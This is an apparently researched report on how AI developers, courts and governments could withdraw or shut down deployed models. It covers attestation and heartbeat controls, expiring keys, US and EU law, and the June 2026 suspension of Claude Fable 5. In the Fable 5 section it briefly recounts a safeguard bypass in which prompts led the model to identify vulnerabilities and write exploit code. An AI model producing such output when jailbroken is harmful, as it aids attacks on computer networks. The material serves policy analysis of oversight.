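Anyone who administers an ordinary computer can read what is in its memory, including a model's weights. Confidential computing is a set of hardware features that prevents this. A developer can use it to supply a model that the customer can run but not copy. The usual design has four steps:

1. The developer encrypts the weights before sending them, so the customer receives a file it cannot read.
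2. The server's processor creates a protected area and encrypts its memory with a key that stays in the chip. It also computes a fingerprint of the software in that area and signs it with a secret built into the chip. This process, called attestation, proves to an outsider what software the chip is running.
3. A key service checks that the signature came from a genuine chip and that the fingerprint matches approved software. If both are correct, the service sends the decryption key through an encrypted channel that ends inside the protected area.
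4. The software decrypts the weights there and runs the model. The customer's staff can send prompts and receive answers but cannot open the area.

The fingerprint also helps a developer enforce an end date. If the approved software stops working on a certain day, a customer might try to install an altered version that keeps running after that date. The altered version would have a different fingerprint, so the key service would not send it the key.

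Connected Gemini follows this design at least in part. It runs in confidential virtual machines, protected areas that each behave like a separate computer, and uses an Intel service for attestation. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* describes these features as protecting the weights and customers' prompts. Google's explanation of how the product works does not mention a decryption key, so the third step is an inference from the usual design. Customers give Google a key for Intel's service, but it identifies a subscriber and does not decrypt the model.

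The protection is strong, but researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from hardware of this kind, especially when they could attach equipment to the machine. Chip makers fix many of the flaws but do not promise that their chips will resist every physical attack. Such attacks are a greater concern in a customer's building than in a cloud company's data centre, because the customer can work on the machine undisturbed. A bank would have little reason to risk a lawsuit for a model it can rent, but a government that had seized the server might consider the effort worthwhile.

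### The 30-minute limit on connected Gemini

Connected Gemini needs a constant internet connection so that Google can keep checking the protected area, an exchange that Google Cloud's *how it works* page calls a heartbeat. If the heartbeat stops for more than 30 consecutive minutes, the virtual machines shut down and stay down until it resumes.

Google presents the heartbeat as a security measure and does not say it would use the heartbeat to withdraw a model. Google could probably do so, though, by refusing to complete the attestation. The model would then stop within about half an hour. The customer could not keep it running by disconnecting it from the network, since that would also break the heartbeat.

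The same connection gives Google a practical way to force an update, though Google does not say whether it replaces models automatically or lets customers choose when to switch. Google manages the software, and the server downloads models over the internet. Google's firewall instructions list the same network addresses and port for model downloads and an attestation service. A customer that blocked that traffic to avoid a new version would probably also lose the heartbeat, and the old version would stop.

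The drawback for the customer is that an ordinary internet failure can stop the model. If a digger cut a cable, a factory that uses Gemini to inspect its products could lose the model for an afternoon because its servers, though still working, could not complete the heartbeat.

### A sealed server from Cirrascale

Cirrascale, a company that rents out AI servers, also offers Gemini through Google Distributed Cloud. Its chief executive, Dave Driggers, told VentureBeat (*Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server*, 2026) that the model exists only in volatile memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. He said that if someone tampers with the protection, the machine shuts down and records the violation, and the customer has to send it back to Cirrascale, Dell or Google before using it again.

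Customers can receive a new version of Gemini through a brief private connection to Google. For customers that never allow a connection, Cirrascale unplugs the server, erases it and delivers another with the new version. Such a swap would be an unusually thorough way to withdraw a model, because it would remove the old copy and supply its replacement in one visit. But Cirrascale cannot do this if the customer won't let its staff into the building.

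Driggers was promoting the product, and parts of the article are hard to reconcile with Google's account. VentureBeat describes the server as fully disconnected, and Driggers implies that it normally runs offline when he says it has to reconnect to Google to load a new model. However, Google's documentation for a very similar Dell server requires a constant connection. The article may concern a separate air-gapped option, since Cirrascale announced both kinds. It is also unclear how a disconnected server could reload the model after a power cut if memory held the only copy. The server may keep an encrypted copy on disk, in which case a power cut would erase only the readable copy.

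### Updates and defects on the air-gapped version

According to Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped*, to bring a new release of the air-gapped software to a site, someone downloads it on a connected computer, carries it in on a portable drive and checks that the file is intact.

Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped Service Specific Terms* require customers that run the system themselves to install each of these releases within 30 days of Google's notice. Google may also make them upgrade to remove a serious security risk. A customer that did not comply would breach its contract, but its existing software would presumably keep running.

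The 30 days begin when Google announces the release. If Google took ten days after discovering a flaw to prepare a correction, a customer could meet the deadline and still be running the flawed version 40 days after the discovery.

Gemini itself seems to fall under a different rule. Under the terms, Google provides the generative models on its agent platform only as part of a "Google-Operated Solution". The customer sends requests to the model but gets no licence to it and may not download any part of it. Google's operators, rather than the customer's staff, would therefore presumably install a new version of Gemini.

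This arrangement limits what Google's best-known assurance about the product covers. Gupta and Haridas, in *Delivering a secure, open, and sovereign digital world*, write that Google "cannot remotely access or shut down" customers' work on the air-gapped version. This is Google's own claim, and Tarre's (2026) trade report, *Google expands on-premises AI for sovereign data needs*, only repeats it, but it is easy to believe of a machine with no outside connection. The assurance does not rule out Google's operators stopping the model from a keyboard on site. The customer could keep them out of the building, but would then have to run an unfamiliar system without them.

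Gupta and Haridas also say that customers may choose another company to operate the air-gapped infrastructure. The published terms appear to rule this out for Gemini, unless the main agreement defines a Google-operated solution broadly enough to include such partners. If a partner operates the system, Google has to ask the partner to stop the model.

One provision in the terms comes close to a recall clause. Google guarantees for a year that its software will perform as its documentation describes. If it does not, and Google decides that repairing or replacing it would not be commercially reasonable, Google notifies the customer, which must "immediately cease use" and receives a refund. The guarantee may not cover a dangerous flaw in Gemini, because the terms treat the model as a service rather than licensed software. A model could also perform as documented and still help users break into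 computer networks.

Google can immediately suspend a customer's use of its models if the customer breaks the security rules. Those rules require the customer to limit access to staff who need it, keep track of the disks that hold the models, and report leaks. A flaw in Gemini would not be a breach of these rules, so Google could not use this right to withdraw a faulty model from a customer that follows them.

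### Deletion and proof

When a customer's use of the air-gapped service ends, the customer must stop using Google's models and delete them from every system it can access. When their order ends, government customers must "delete or destroy" any models they have received. The duty also covers versions of Google's models that the customer has fine-tuned. The customer may keep an adapter, a small add-on trained on its own data, but it is of little use without the underlying model.

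These clauses do not require the customer to certify the deletion, but the terms apply the main agreement's "Reporting Verification" provisions to the customer's security duties. That title suggests that Google may check what the customer reports, but the service terms don't establish whether inspectors could enter a secure site or search its backups. A negotiated contract could include a signed certificate and an audit, but an auditor could examine only the disks the customer produced.

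Old disks complicate deletion. Google's parts list for the connected server includes a Dell service called "Keep Your Hard Drive", which normally lets a customer keep failed drives rather than return them. The service protects the customer's data, but it could also leave the customer with part of a model after the contract ends.

If every stored copy is encrypted and the developer destroys the only decryption key, the copies become useless, so the developer doesn't need to find each backup. This works only if nobody has extracted the key or the unencrypted weights.

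### Microsoft, AWS, Cohere and Mistral

Microsoft and AWS also sell systems for customers' premises. Driggers argued that these are "a lot different" from his product, which places the model itself outside the developer's cloud. He was talking about competitors, but buyers should still ask where the model runs. If the on-site equipment only passes prompts to a model in an AWS data centre, there is no local copy to withdraw, and AWS can stop the model as it would for any other customer.

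If the equipment holds a full copy of the model, how a developer can withdraw it depends on who administers the equipment. AWS owns and manages its Outposts racks even when they are in a customer's building, so a developer would probably have to approach AWS first. Microsoft's Azure Local runs on hardware in the customer's building and can operate without a connection. Microsoft might need OpenAI's permission to install OpenAI's models there, and the published summaries of Microsoft's licence do not address customers' sites.

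The Canadian developer Cohere and the French developer Mistral install models privately for companies and governments. Large customers usually negotiate the terms of these installations, including any rules on updates, audits and deletion. If the developer delivers readable weights, the customer has the technical means to keep using the model after the licence expires. Google's terms are an example of what a developer might ask for, but they aren't evidence of what Cohere's or Mistral's customers have accepted.

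Mistral has also published the weights of several models under the Apache 2.0 licence. The copyright permission in that licence is perpetual and irrevocable, so Mistral could not lawfully demand copies of these models back, even if it found a flaw in them.

The table compares the arrangements that Google and Cirrascale describe publicly.

| Product | Who manages the software | How a new version arrives | What could stop the old version |
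|---|---|---|---|
| Connected Gemini | Google | Over the internet | Probably Google, by ending the heartbeat |
| Air-gapped Gemini | Google's operators, under the published terms | By portable drive | Someone on site |
| Cirrascale's server, if it never connects | Cirrascale | In a replacement server | The customer, by turning it off, or Cirrascale, by removing it |

### Keys that expire

When a licence ends, the developer has a contractual right to have the model turned off, but the customer still has to do it. If the customer refuses, the developer needs a court or some other remedy. With an expiring key, the developer can withdraw the model by not renewing the key. If no new key arrives before the old one expires, the software in the protected area stops the model and erases the readable weights.

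Suppose a site renews its key every 30 days and last did so on 1 December. On 2 December the developer finds a severe flaw and asks the customer to stop using the model, but the customer refuses. The current key remains valid until 31 December, so the customer can use the flawed model for another 29 days. The remaining time would be only one day if the developer found the flaw on 30 December, and it averages 15 days for a flaw found at a random time.

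A daily key would reduce the longest wait to one day, but the site would lose the model whenever it missed a renewal, perhaps because the developer's key service failed or the employee who handles renewals was ill. Sites can protect themselves by renewing well before the old key expires. With a 30-day key and weekly renewal, a site still has 23 days left when the next renewal is due.

| Life of each key | Renewal | Longest use after the developer refuses to renew | Interruption the site can always survive |
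|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Every 30 days | 30 days | None |
| 30 days | Every 7 days | 30 days | 23 days |
| 7 days | Every day | 7 days | 6 days |
| 30 minutes | Continuous, as with Gemini's heartbeat | About 30 minutes | About 30 minutes |

Early renewal protects the site but delays the developer's ability to withdraw the model. Under the weekly arrangement, the customer always has a fairly new key, so if a flaw is found at a random moment, the customer can keep using the model for an average of 26.5 days instead of 15. No renewal schedule avoids this trade-off, because a refusal to renew affects the machine in the same way as a broken connection. A site that can run for ten days without renewal can also run for ten days after the developer refuses to renew.

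The developer could add a stop order, a signed message that the protected software must obey at once. A connected site would stop within minutes of a warning, even with a 30-day key. A customer could disconnect the machine before the order arrived, but it would still lose the model when the key expired. For a hospital, this combination seems better than a very short key, because frequent outages may do it more harm than a small risk of deliberate misuse.

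An expiring key can also give a developer more power than its contract does. The developer could refuse to renew the key because of a disputed bill. If the developer went bankrupt, there might be nobody to issue the next key. A cautious customer would ask for a contract that limits the reasons for refusal and names someone else to renew the key if the developer goes out of business.

### Sites that never connect

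A disconnected site can't get a new key from the developer's server. If the customer runs its own key service on site, it can restart the model at any time. The developer then has no technical means of stopping the copy, and its right to do so depends on the customer's cooperation. Alternatively, the developer can issue keys that expire and have someone bring in each new one on a drive. If no new key arrives, the model stops when the current one expires.

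A shutdown date also requires a clock that the customer cannot change. A connected copy of Gemini can get the time from Google's servers, but on an isolated network the customer's administrators normally set the clock and could turn it back to keep an old key valid. A tamper-resistant clock inside the protected hardware would make this harder. The developer could also limit the number of requests the model answers on one key, though a busy site might then reach the limit sooner than expected.

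Google seems to have chosen to let its most isolated customers run their systems without it. Gupta and Haridas describe the air-gapped version as "designed to remain disconnected in perpetuity", which fits poorly with a key that Google must renew every month. They also describe a separate product, Google Cloud Dedicated, which a local partner runs. If its connection to Google breaks, the system changes its keys so that Google has no access, and the partner can keep running it for up to 12 months. The partner can also block Google's updates in exceptional circumstances. Whether or not this product runs Gemini, it shows that Google is willing to design a system that keeps working without its consent.

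Many government customers want a copy that the developer cannot disable. An agency that follows the June 2026 presidential memorandum could hardly accept a date on which a private company might disable its model. It could still use expiring keys if its own officials issued them, and someone in the government would then have to decide each month to keep the model running. The officials could promise to withhold the next key after a credible warning from the developer, in which case the model would stop even if the staff who used it did nothing. The developer would still be unable to stop the model on its own.

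## What a court or regulator could order, and what a government could refuse

A US court could order a cloud company to stop running a model within days, but only if the developer can show a right to demand it. A developer that sues a US agency can usually win only money. The European Commission can require a developer to withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, but that would not give the developer control of copies that others hold. No developer is known to have sued a host to make it stop running a frontier model, so these conclusions are inferences from general law.

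### Contract, trade secret and copyright claims

Suppose Anthropic finds a dangerous flaw in a Claude model on Bedrock and AWS refuses to stop serving it. To sue for breach of contract, Anthropic has to identify a promise that AWS has broken. If their unpublished contract lets Anthropic require a suspension, the claim is fairly simple. If it doesn't, AWS breaks no promise by continuing to serve the model.

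Anthropic could also sue over the weights under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, which protects information that is valuable because it is secret, provided its owner takes reasonable steps to guard it. Weights fit that description well, since a rival that obtained them could run the model at once. A court can order a company to stop using a secret if the company has no consent to use it and owes a duty to limit its use. AWS has Anthropic's consent for as long as its licence lasts, so the claim is useful only when the licence has ended or AWS has gone beyond it. The claim would not work for openly published weights such as gpt-oss, which are not secret.

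Whether copyright protects model weights is unsettled. US copyright requires a human author and some creativity, and the Supreme Court held in *Feist v. Rural* (1991) that hard work alone is not enough. Training software calculates the weights, so nobody at Anthropic chooses the individual numbers. Copyright also excludes systems and methods of operation, and a court could see weights as the working parts of a machine.

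One argument for copyright protection is that engineers choose the data, the design and the behaviour to reward. Copyright law also protects computer programs, which it defines as instructions that a computer uses "directly or indirectly" to bring about a result. It covers compiled programs, even though nobody writes their numbers by hand either. The comparison is imperfect because a compiler translates something a programmer wrote, while training extracts patterns from text that mostly came from other people. The case against protection therefore looks somewhat stronger, at least for a model trained mainly on other people's text.

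A developer would gain a lot if courts accepted that copyright covers models. Under a 1993 appeals court decision, loading a program into a computer's memory counts as copying it, so a host that restarted a model after its licence had ended might infringe. A court can order the destruction of infringing copies in its final judgment, which comes closer to full withdrawal than most remedies. Before suing, an American developer would normally need the Copyright Office to register its claim or refuse to do so.

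The parts of the model's running software that people wrote are easier to protect. An order covering only that software might achieve little, because the host could write or buy a substitute.

Like a trade secret claim, a copyright claim fails while the host is acting within its licence. OpenAI could not successfully sue Microsoft for infringement for running a model that Microsoft is licensed to use through 2032. Even if Microsoft broke a promise in the licence, courts would treat that as infringement only if the promise limited what the licence covered. A developer that wants to use copyright against a host should therefore write the licence so that it lapses or pauses when the developer gives a safety warning.

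### What a judge would need before stopping a model

Winning the argument about rights does not guarantee an order to stop. In *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a patent case, the Supreme Court rejected the idea that an owner who proves infringement should almost automatically get an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. As the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California summarised the test in Anthropic's case, a plaintiff must show that:

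- it has suffered an injury that a court cannot repair later;
- money would not compensate it adequately;
- the balance of hardships between the two sides justifies an order;
- the order would not harm the public interest.

A developer could struggle to show the first of these because the injury has to be its own. If someone used Claude to break into a hospital's network, the hospital would suffer most. Anthropic could point to damage to its reputation, exposure to lawsuits and loss of control over the model. A judge would be sceptical if Anthropic had waited a month to sue or was still selling the same model on its own service.

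Damages are a poor substitute for shutting the model down, partly because the developer's financial loss may be small or impossible to calculate. Anthropic might even earn more if AWS kept selling the flawed model. The contract may also cap what AWS has to pay. Any award would probably come long after the dispute began and would not help the people harmed in the meantime.

The other two factors depend on how dangerous the flaw is and who relies on the model. A demonstrated attack on hospitals would weigh heavily in Anthropic's favour, but a theoretical flaw might not outweigh a sudden outage for thousands of customers. A judge might also order something milder than a full shutdown. When Judge Rita Lin considered an injunction for Anthropic, she had to address a Supreme Court statement that courts should not add an injunction if a "less drastic remedy" is enough. By similar reasoning, a judge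 could order AWS to install a filter that blocks the attack and leave the model running.

Whether a court would grant an order before trial also depends on the kind of withdrawal. An order to stop serving a model preserves the position until trial, and the host can restart the model if the developer loses. An order to install a replacement would place a greater burden on the host, and the court would have to judge whether the new version works. A court is least likely to order deletion before trial, because deletion cannot be reversed and could destroy evidence.

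An injunction against the host binds the host, its employees and others who knowingly help it disobey. A customer with its own copy would not be bound merely because it bought the model from the host, so the developer might have to sue that customer separately.

### How quickly an order could come

A federal court can issue a temporary restraining order within hours or days. If the judge issues it without hearing the other side, it normally lasts at most 14 days and can be extended once by the same length. A preliminary injunction can last until the end of the case, but the developer must show that it will probably win and would probably suffer irreparable harm without the injunction. The court usually also requires the developer to post money or a bond in case the injunction proves wrong.

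Anthropic's lawsuit in California is a rough guide to how quickly a court could act. The company won a preliminary injunction in the same month it sued, but the final ruling took five more months. A case about a technical flaw could move faster if the developer could demonstrate the attack in court, or slower if both sides needed experts to test the model.

The contract may instead send disputes to private arbitration. Arbitration is often confidential, which could help if a public hearing would reveal how the attack works. Many arbitration rules allow an emergency arbitrator to act before the full panel is appointed. Under the American Arbitration Association's commercial rules, the association appoints one within one business day of receiving a proper request. But an arbitrator cannot punish a party for contempt, so if the host ignored the order, the developer would have to ask a court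 to enforce it.

Developers and hosts can avoid some of this delay when they draft the contract. They could name an expert to test alleged flaws, require the host to pause the model during the tests, and let either side seek emergency relief in court. They could also agree that money would not be an adequate remedy, though a judge might not treat that as conclusive.

### When the developer goes bankrupt

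A host may keep its rights even if the developer goes bankrupt. In a US bankruptcy, a company can usually "reject" a contract that burdens it, meaning it stops performing. If the rejected contract is a licence of intellectual property, section 365(n) of the Bankruptcy Code lets the licensee either treat the licence as ended or keep the rights it had just before the bankruptcy, for the rest of the term and any extension it was entitled to.

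If OpenAI went bankrupt and rejected its agreement with Microsoft, Microsoft could choose to keep using the models through 2032, as long as it paid any royalties due. This would hold even if copyright does not protect the weights, because the section also covers trade secrets. A buyer of OpenAI's business could not take the models back simply by rejecting the licence.

The section does little for safety, because Microsoft could not use it to make OpenAI train a corrected version of the model. If a flaw emerged after the engineers had left, Microsoft would still have the right to run the model but might have nobody to repair it. A condition that already limited the licence, such as a pause after a safety warning, would arguably survive with the licence.

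If the host goes bankrupt, an automatic stay generally prevents others from ending its contracts or recovering property from it without the bankruptcy court's permission. A developer that found a dangerous flaw in its model would need that permission too.

### Why claims against the US government usually end in money

The federal government can be sued only where it has consented, and for most disputes of this kind it has consented only to claims for money. Under 28 U.S.C. 1498, the owner of a patent or copyright that the government uses without permission can claim "reasonable and entire compensation" in the Court of Federal Claims, but cannot get an injunction. The same rule applies when a contractor uses the patent or copyright for the government with its authorisation or consent. If copyright protects Claude's weights and the Department of War authorised Palantir to keep running a copy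 without a licence, Anthropic could claim payment from the government but could not use copyright to make Palantir stop.

Section 1498 does not cover trade secrets, and the Defend Trade Secrets Act exempts otherwise lawful activity by government bodies. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property that the government must pay for taking. The remedy under that decision is also compensation rather than an order to stop using the secret.

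Contract claims have similar limits. A company with an ordinary federal procurement contract first submits its claim to the contracting officer, the official responsible for the contract. It can then challenge the officer's decision before an agency appeals board or in the Court of Federal Claims. That court can award money and sometimes declare each side's rights under the contract. It might declare that an agency's licence has ended, which would put pressure on the agency, but it has no general power to order the agency to switch off a model. Other federal courts usually decline cases that are really about a contract, however the company describes them.

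Judge Lin could issue an injunction because Anthropic alleged retaliation and misuse of legal powers, not a breach of contract. In the parallel case, Anthropic told the appeals court that it had never disputed the department's right to choose its contractors and negotiate terms. A developer that wanted a court to stop the department from running a model would have to identify a law the department was breaking, and running a flawed model does not obviously break one.

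Meanwhile, the standard terms usually require the developer to keep working. If it stops and the agency terminates the contract for default, the agency may charge it the extra cost of buying a replacement. A developer that let a key expire to stop a model would take that risk unless its contract allowed it to.

### What the Defense Production Act could compel

The government can also try to make a developer supply a model against its will. On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. He said that if the company refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or might invoke the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence.

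Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, explains that the government's legal position depends on what it demands. It can clearly require a company to fill defence orders before other customers' orders, and it regularly does so. The act also lets the president require a company to accept contracts, and lets him "allocate" goods and services on conditions he thinks necessary. The government has rarely used the allocation power since the Korean War.

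The last row of the table applies the same reasoning to a model that the developer has withdrawn.

| Demand | The government's argument | The developer's main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Serve defence users first | The power is well established | Little, if it already sells the service |
| Supply the model without usage limits | It is the same model on different terms | It sells the model to nobody on those terms |
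| Retrain the model without safeguards | "Services" under the act include developing critical technology | This is a new product, and compelling it may violate free speech |
| Keep supplying a withdrawn model | The developer still has the weights and can run them | It no longer supplies that product |

Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government on the second demand. He considers forced retraining harder to justify, because the act does not clearly allow the government to order products a company doesn't make, and courts are wary of agencies that use ambiguous wording to claim vast powers. He compares forced retraining to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. One judge refused, though the government was relying on a weaker law in that case.

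The fourth demand would depend partly on what the developer had done elsewhere. Commerce Department rules let a company reject a priority order for an item it does not supply, unless the department directs otherwise. A developer that had withdrawn a model from every customer could argue much more convincingly that it does not supply the model than one that had cut off only the Pentagon. In Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*, an expert on the act said that the government had never used it to compel a company to make a product the company considered unsafe.

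The act would matter most for a model on the developer's own servers, for expiring keys and for future versions. The department does not need it to keep running a copy it already has, since Anthropic cannot reach that copy. The act no longer lets the government seize property, a power that Taxpayers for Common Sense notes Congress allowed to expire in 1953. An order to deliver a copy of the weights could have much the same effect as seizure, but the government would have to defend it as compelled supply.

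A company that wilfully disobeys a valid order commits a crime. Rozenshtein therefore expects a developer to comply under protest and immediately ask for a temporary restraining order. If the model then caused harm, the developer would have some protection, because the act shields companies from damages for what they do to comply.

The threat never reached a court. According to Lawfare, the administration had apparently dropped it by 27 February in favour of the supply-chain designation and a government-wide ban. The threat may still have affected other developers, who now know the government is willing to consider such an order.

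The main powers of the Defense Production Act were due to expire on 30 September 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft of part of a stopgap funding law, proposed extending them to 11 December. The president signed the law in early September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The final law apparently kept the extension, because The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining* describes him using the act on 22 October.

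Congress may narrow the act when it next renews it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), a House bill would extend it to 2031 but allow priority orders only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. A House committee approved the bill by 41 votes to none in April. If the act lapsed, agencies could not issue new priority contracts. They could arguably still place orders under existing contracts, as Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* concluded during a lapse in 2025.

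### The order to continue for six months

In his announcement of 27 February, Hegseth also told Anthropic to continue its services "for a period of no more than six months". President Trump had threatened consequences if the company was unhelpful, but neither he nor Hegseth cited a law that would require it to continue.

Existing contracts could have obliged Anthropic to keep providing services, but only the services and periods those contracts covered. The Defense Production Act might also have done so if the government had issued a formal order under it. A social media post alone is a weak basis for either kind of obligation. The words "no more than" also set a maximum, so it is unclear whether Anthropic would have disobeyed by stopping after two months.

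Continuing the service may have required very little from Anthropic where a classified network held a fixed copy of the model, because the department could run that copy without help. The department had given its officials 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products. It would have needed Anthropic's cooperation more for services that ran on Anthropic's own computers and for help from the company's engineers during the transition.

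The order was never tested, so it remains undecided whether the government could have forced Anthropic to keep working. The company had already offered to help with the change of supplier, and Lin blocked Hegseth's directive within a month and later ruled against it for other reasons.

### The European Commission's power to require a recall

Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may request that a provider restrict the availability of a general-purpose model, withdraw it or recall it, where this is necessary and appropriate. No US court has this power by default. A provider that does not comply can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

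The Commission can first open a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, for instance by adding a filter, the Commission can make the promise binding instead of demanding a recall. It has had the power to enforce the rules for these models only since 2 August 2026, so there is little evidence of how quickly it would act.

The act defines recall and withdrawal for an AI "system", the finished product built around a model, but Article 93 applies both words to a model. Withdrawal means preventing a system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. A recall presumably includes disabling copies already in use, but the act does not settle whether the provider must get every host to delete the weights.

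A provider can comply with a withdrawal order directly where it runs the model itself. For Claude on Bedrock, Anthropic would have to ask AWS, which would probably agree, as it did in June 2026 when a US export order backed Anthropic's request. If the weights were openly published, the provider could only stop distributing them and warn users, and the Commission would have to decide whether that was enough.

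Article 93 applies to the model's provider, so the Commission could not use it to give AWS orders about a model that Anthropic provides. National regulators have separate powers over AI systems and can use them against distributors and the organisations that use those systems. They might be able to make a European bank disable a risky system even if the model's developer could do nothing. A host could keep running the same model in Virginia for American customers, because the Commission is concerned with the EU market.

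Military copies fall largely outside this scheme, because the act does not apply to AI systems that organisations supply or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If the French army ran such a system on its own servers, a recall of the commercial model would not oblige the army to stop using it. The exclusion refers to systems rather than models, so the developer would still have to follow the rules for the model it sells to everyone else. If the army also used its system for civilian work, the exclusion would no longer cover that use.

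### The same flaw in two courts

Suppose Anthropic discovers that a string of characters makes a Claude model help users attack computer networks. The same flaw affects the copy on Amazon Bedrock and the Claude Gov model that the Department of War uses through Palantir. Anthropic asks AWS and the department to stop running both. AWS says the evidence is too weak, and the department says the model is supporting an operation.

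Anthropic asks a federal court for a temporary restraining order against AWS. It demonstrates the attack privately to the judge and shows that it has stopped the model on its own service. If the contract gives Anthropic a right to demand suspension, the court's first order, perhaps within a week, would probably require AWS to block the attack or stop serving the model until a fuller hearing. AWS would have to keep the weights. The main uncertainty is whether the contract, which is unpublished, supports Anthropic's demand. If it doesn't, the judge would probably refuse the order, however alarming the demonstration.

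Anthropic has no contract with the department covering this copy, so it cannot bring an ordinary contract claim. If it asks a federal district court to stop the department from using the model, the court would likely refuse at first, probably because it lacks the power to hear what is really a dispute about supply. Even a judge who accepted the case would hesitate to switch off a tool during a military operation. The main uncertainty is whether Anthropic could find a law, other than contract or copyright law, that the department was breaking.

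Anthropic could sue Palantir instead. Section 1498 would block a copyright claim if the government had authorised the use, but a judge could still award damages if Palantir had broken its contract with Anthropic. Ordering Palantir to shut the model down would be much harder, because the government would almost certainly ask to be heard, and its own staff might be able to keep the copy running without Palantir.

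## How long withdrawals and removals have taken

In June 2026 Anthropic and AWS announced that they were cutting off Claude Fable 5 within hours of a government order. The Pentagon was reportedly still using Claude in one of its systems more than 200 days after it told its staff to remove Anthropic's products. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, and its users could switch to another Claude model at once. The Pentagon had spent much longer building Claude into its work and wanted a replacement before giving it up.

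### The order against Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 has stronger safeguards and was released for general use. Only a small group of partners received Mythos 5, for defensive cybersecurity. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday, Anthropic received an export control directive, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from accessing either model. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department issued the order.

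The directive did not bar Americans from using the models. But it took effect immediately, and according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The company therefore suspended both models for everyone.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The government's letter to Anthropic gave no details, so the company had to work out what the concern was. Anthropic later reported that every other model it tested could produce the same exploit code, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. The company ran these tests itself and had an interest in the result.

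Anthropic complied but publicly objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over a narrow bypass, in a statement quoted in Virtualization Review's *As Mythos & Fable Flounder from Feds, Claude Flies on Foundry* (2026). The episode is therefore good evidence of how fast a developer and its hosts can obey a government.

### Did every copy stop at the same time?

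The most precise times come from IsDown, a service that collects companies' status notices. Its copy of Anthropic's notice, *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), is stamped 12:50 a.m. on 13 June. Its copy of AWS's notice, *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), is stamped 1:26 a.m., 36 minutes later. IsDown does not state the time zone, but Coordinated Universal Time seems likely because IsDown also dates both incidents to 12 June. If so, Anthropic posted its notice about three and a half hours after receiving the directive.

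These are the times of the notices, and the models may have stopped somewhat earlier or later. It is unclear from AWS's notice whether its engineers had already finished. The gap between the two notices is still the best available indication of how much time Anthropic lost by having to ask AWS. That delay was probably short, though both companies were under the same government pressure.

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, also suspended Fable 5 everywhere in its coding assistant, Copilot, on 12 June. It reported the suspension that day in a note added to its launch announcement (GitHub, 2026). Other Claude models continued to work.

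The timing on Microsoft Foundry is less certain. When Microsoft launched Fable 5 there, it said the model powered agents in GitHub Copilot, so the suspension in Copilot suggests that Foundry lost the model on the same day. Anthropic operates Claude on Foundry and could have stopped the model without waiting for Microsoft. But Microsoft did not add a note about the suspension to its launch post and has not publicly said when it took effect on Foundry.

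There is even less evidence about Google's platform, formerly called Vertex AI. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* record the arrival of Fable 5 on 9 June but no removal by the end of the month, although Google does use these notes to announce some withdrawals, including that of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 1 June. Access to Fable 5 had evidently ended by 30 June, when Anthropic wrote that it would "re-enable access on AWS, Google Cloud, and Microsoft Foundry".

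The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5 for every enterprise* (2026) claims that Bedrock, Foundry, Copilot and other services "all lost it at once". That may be roughly right, but the companies' notices support it only for Bedrock and Copilot, and for Copilot they establish only the day, not the time.

The suspension also reached companies that pass requests on to the hosts. Vercel's AI Gateway gives software developers access to many companies' models through one connection. Vercel told customers in *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* that it had suspended the model for all users and did not know if or when access would return. Vercel's cooperation was hardly necessary, because a gateway cannot supply a model once every host refuses its requests.

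### How Fable 5 came back

The government lifted the controls on the evening of 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that the government had already let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for selected US organisations on 26 June, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company that weeks of negotiations had produced "significant progress".

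Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. It has not said when the classifier was ready, so it is unclear how much of the 18 days was spent on the repair and how much on testing and negotiation.

The repair also changed what customers got. When the classifier blocks a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Anthropic acknowledged that this would now happen more often during harmless coding work. *Fable's Return and Fallout* mentions complaints, within days of the model's return, that its performance had declined. In *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway*, Zheng (2026) told Vercel's customers that they were getting the same model as before with updated classifiers. The classifier could explain at least some of the complaints, since users expecting Fable 5 may well find Opus 4.8's answers worse.

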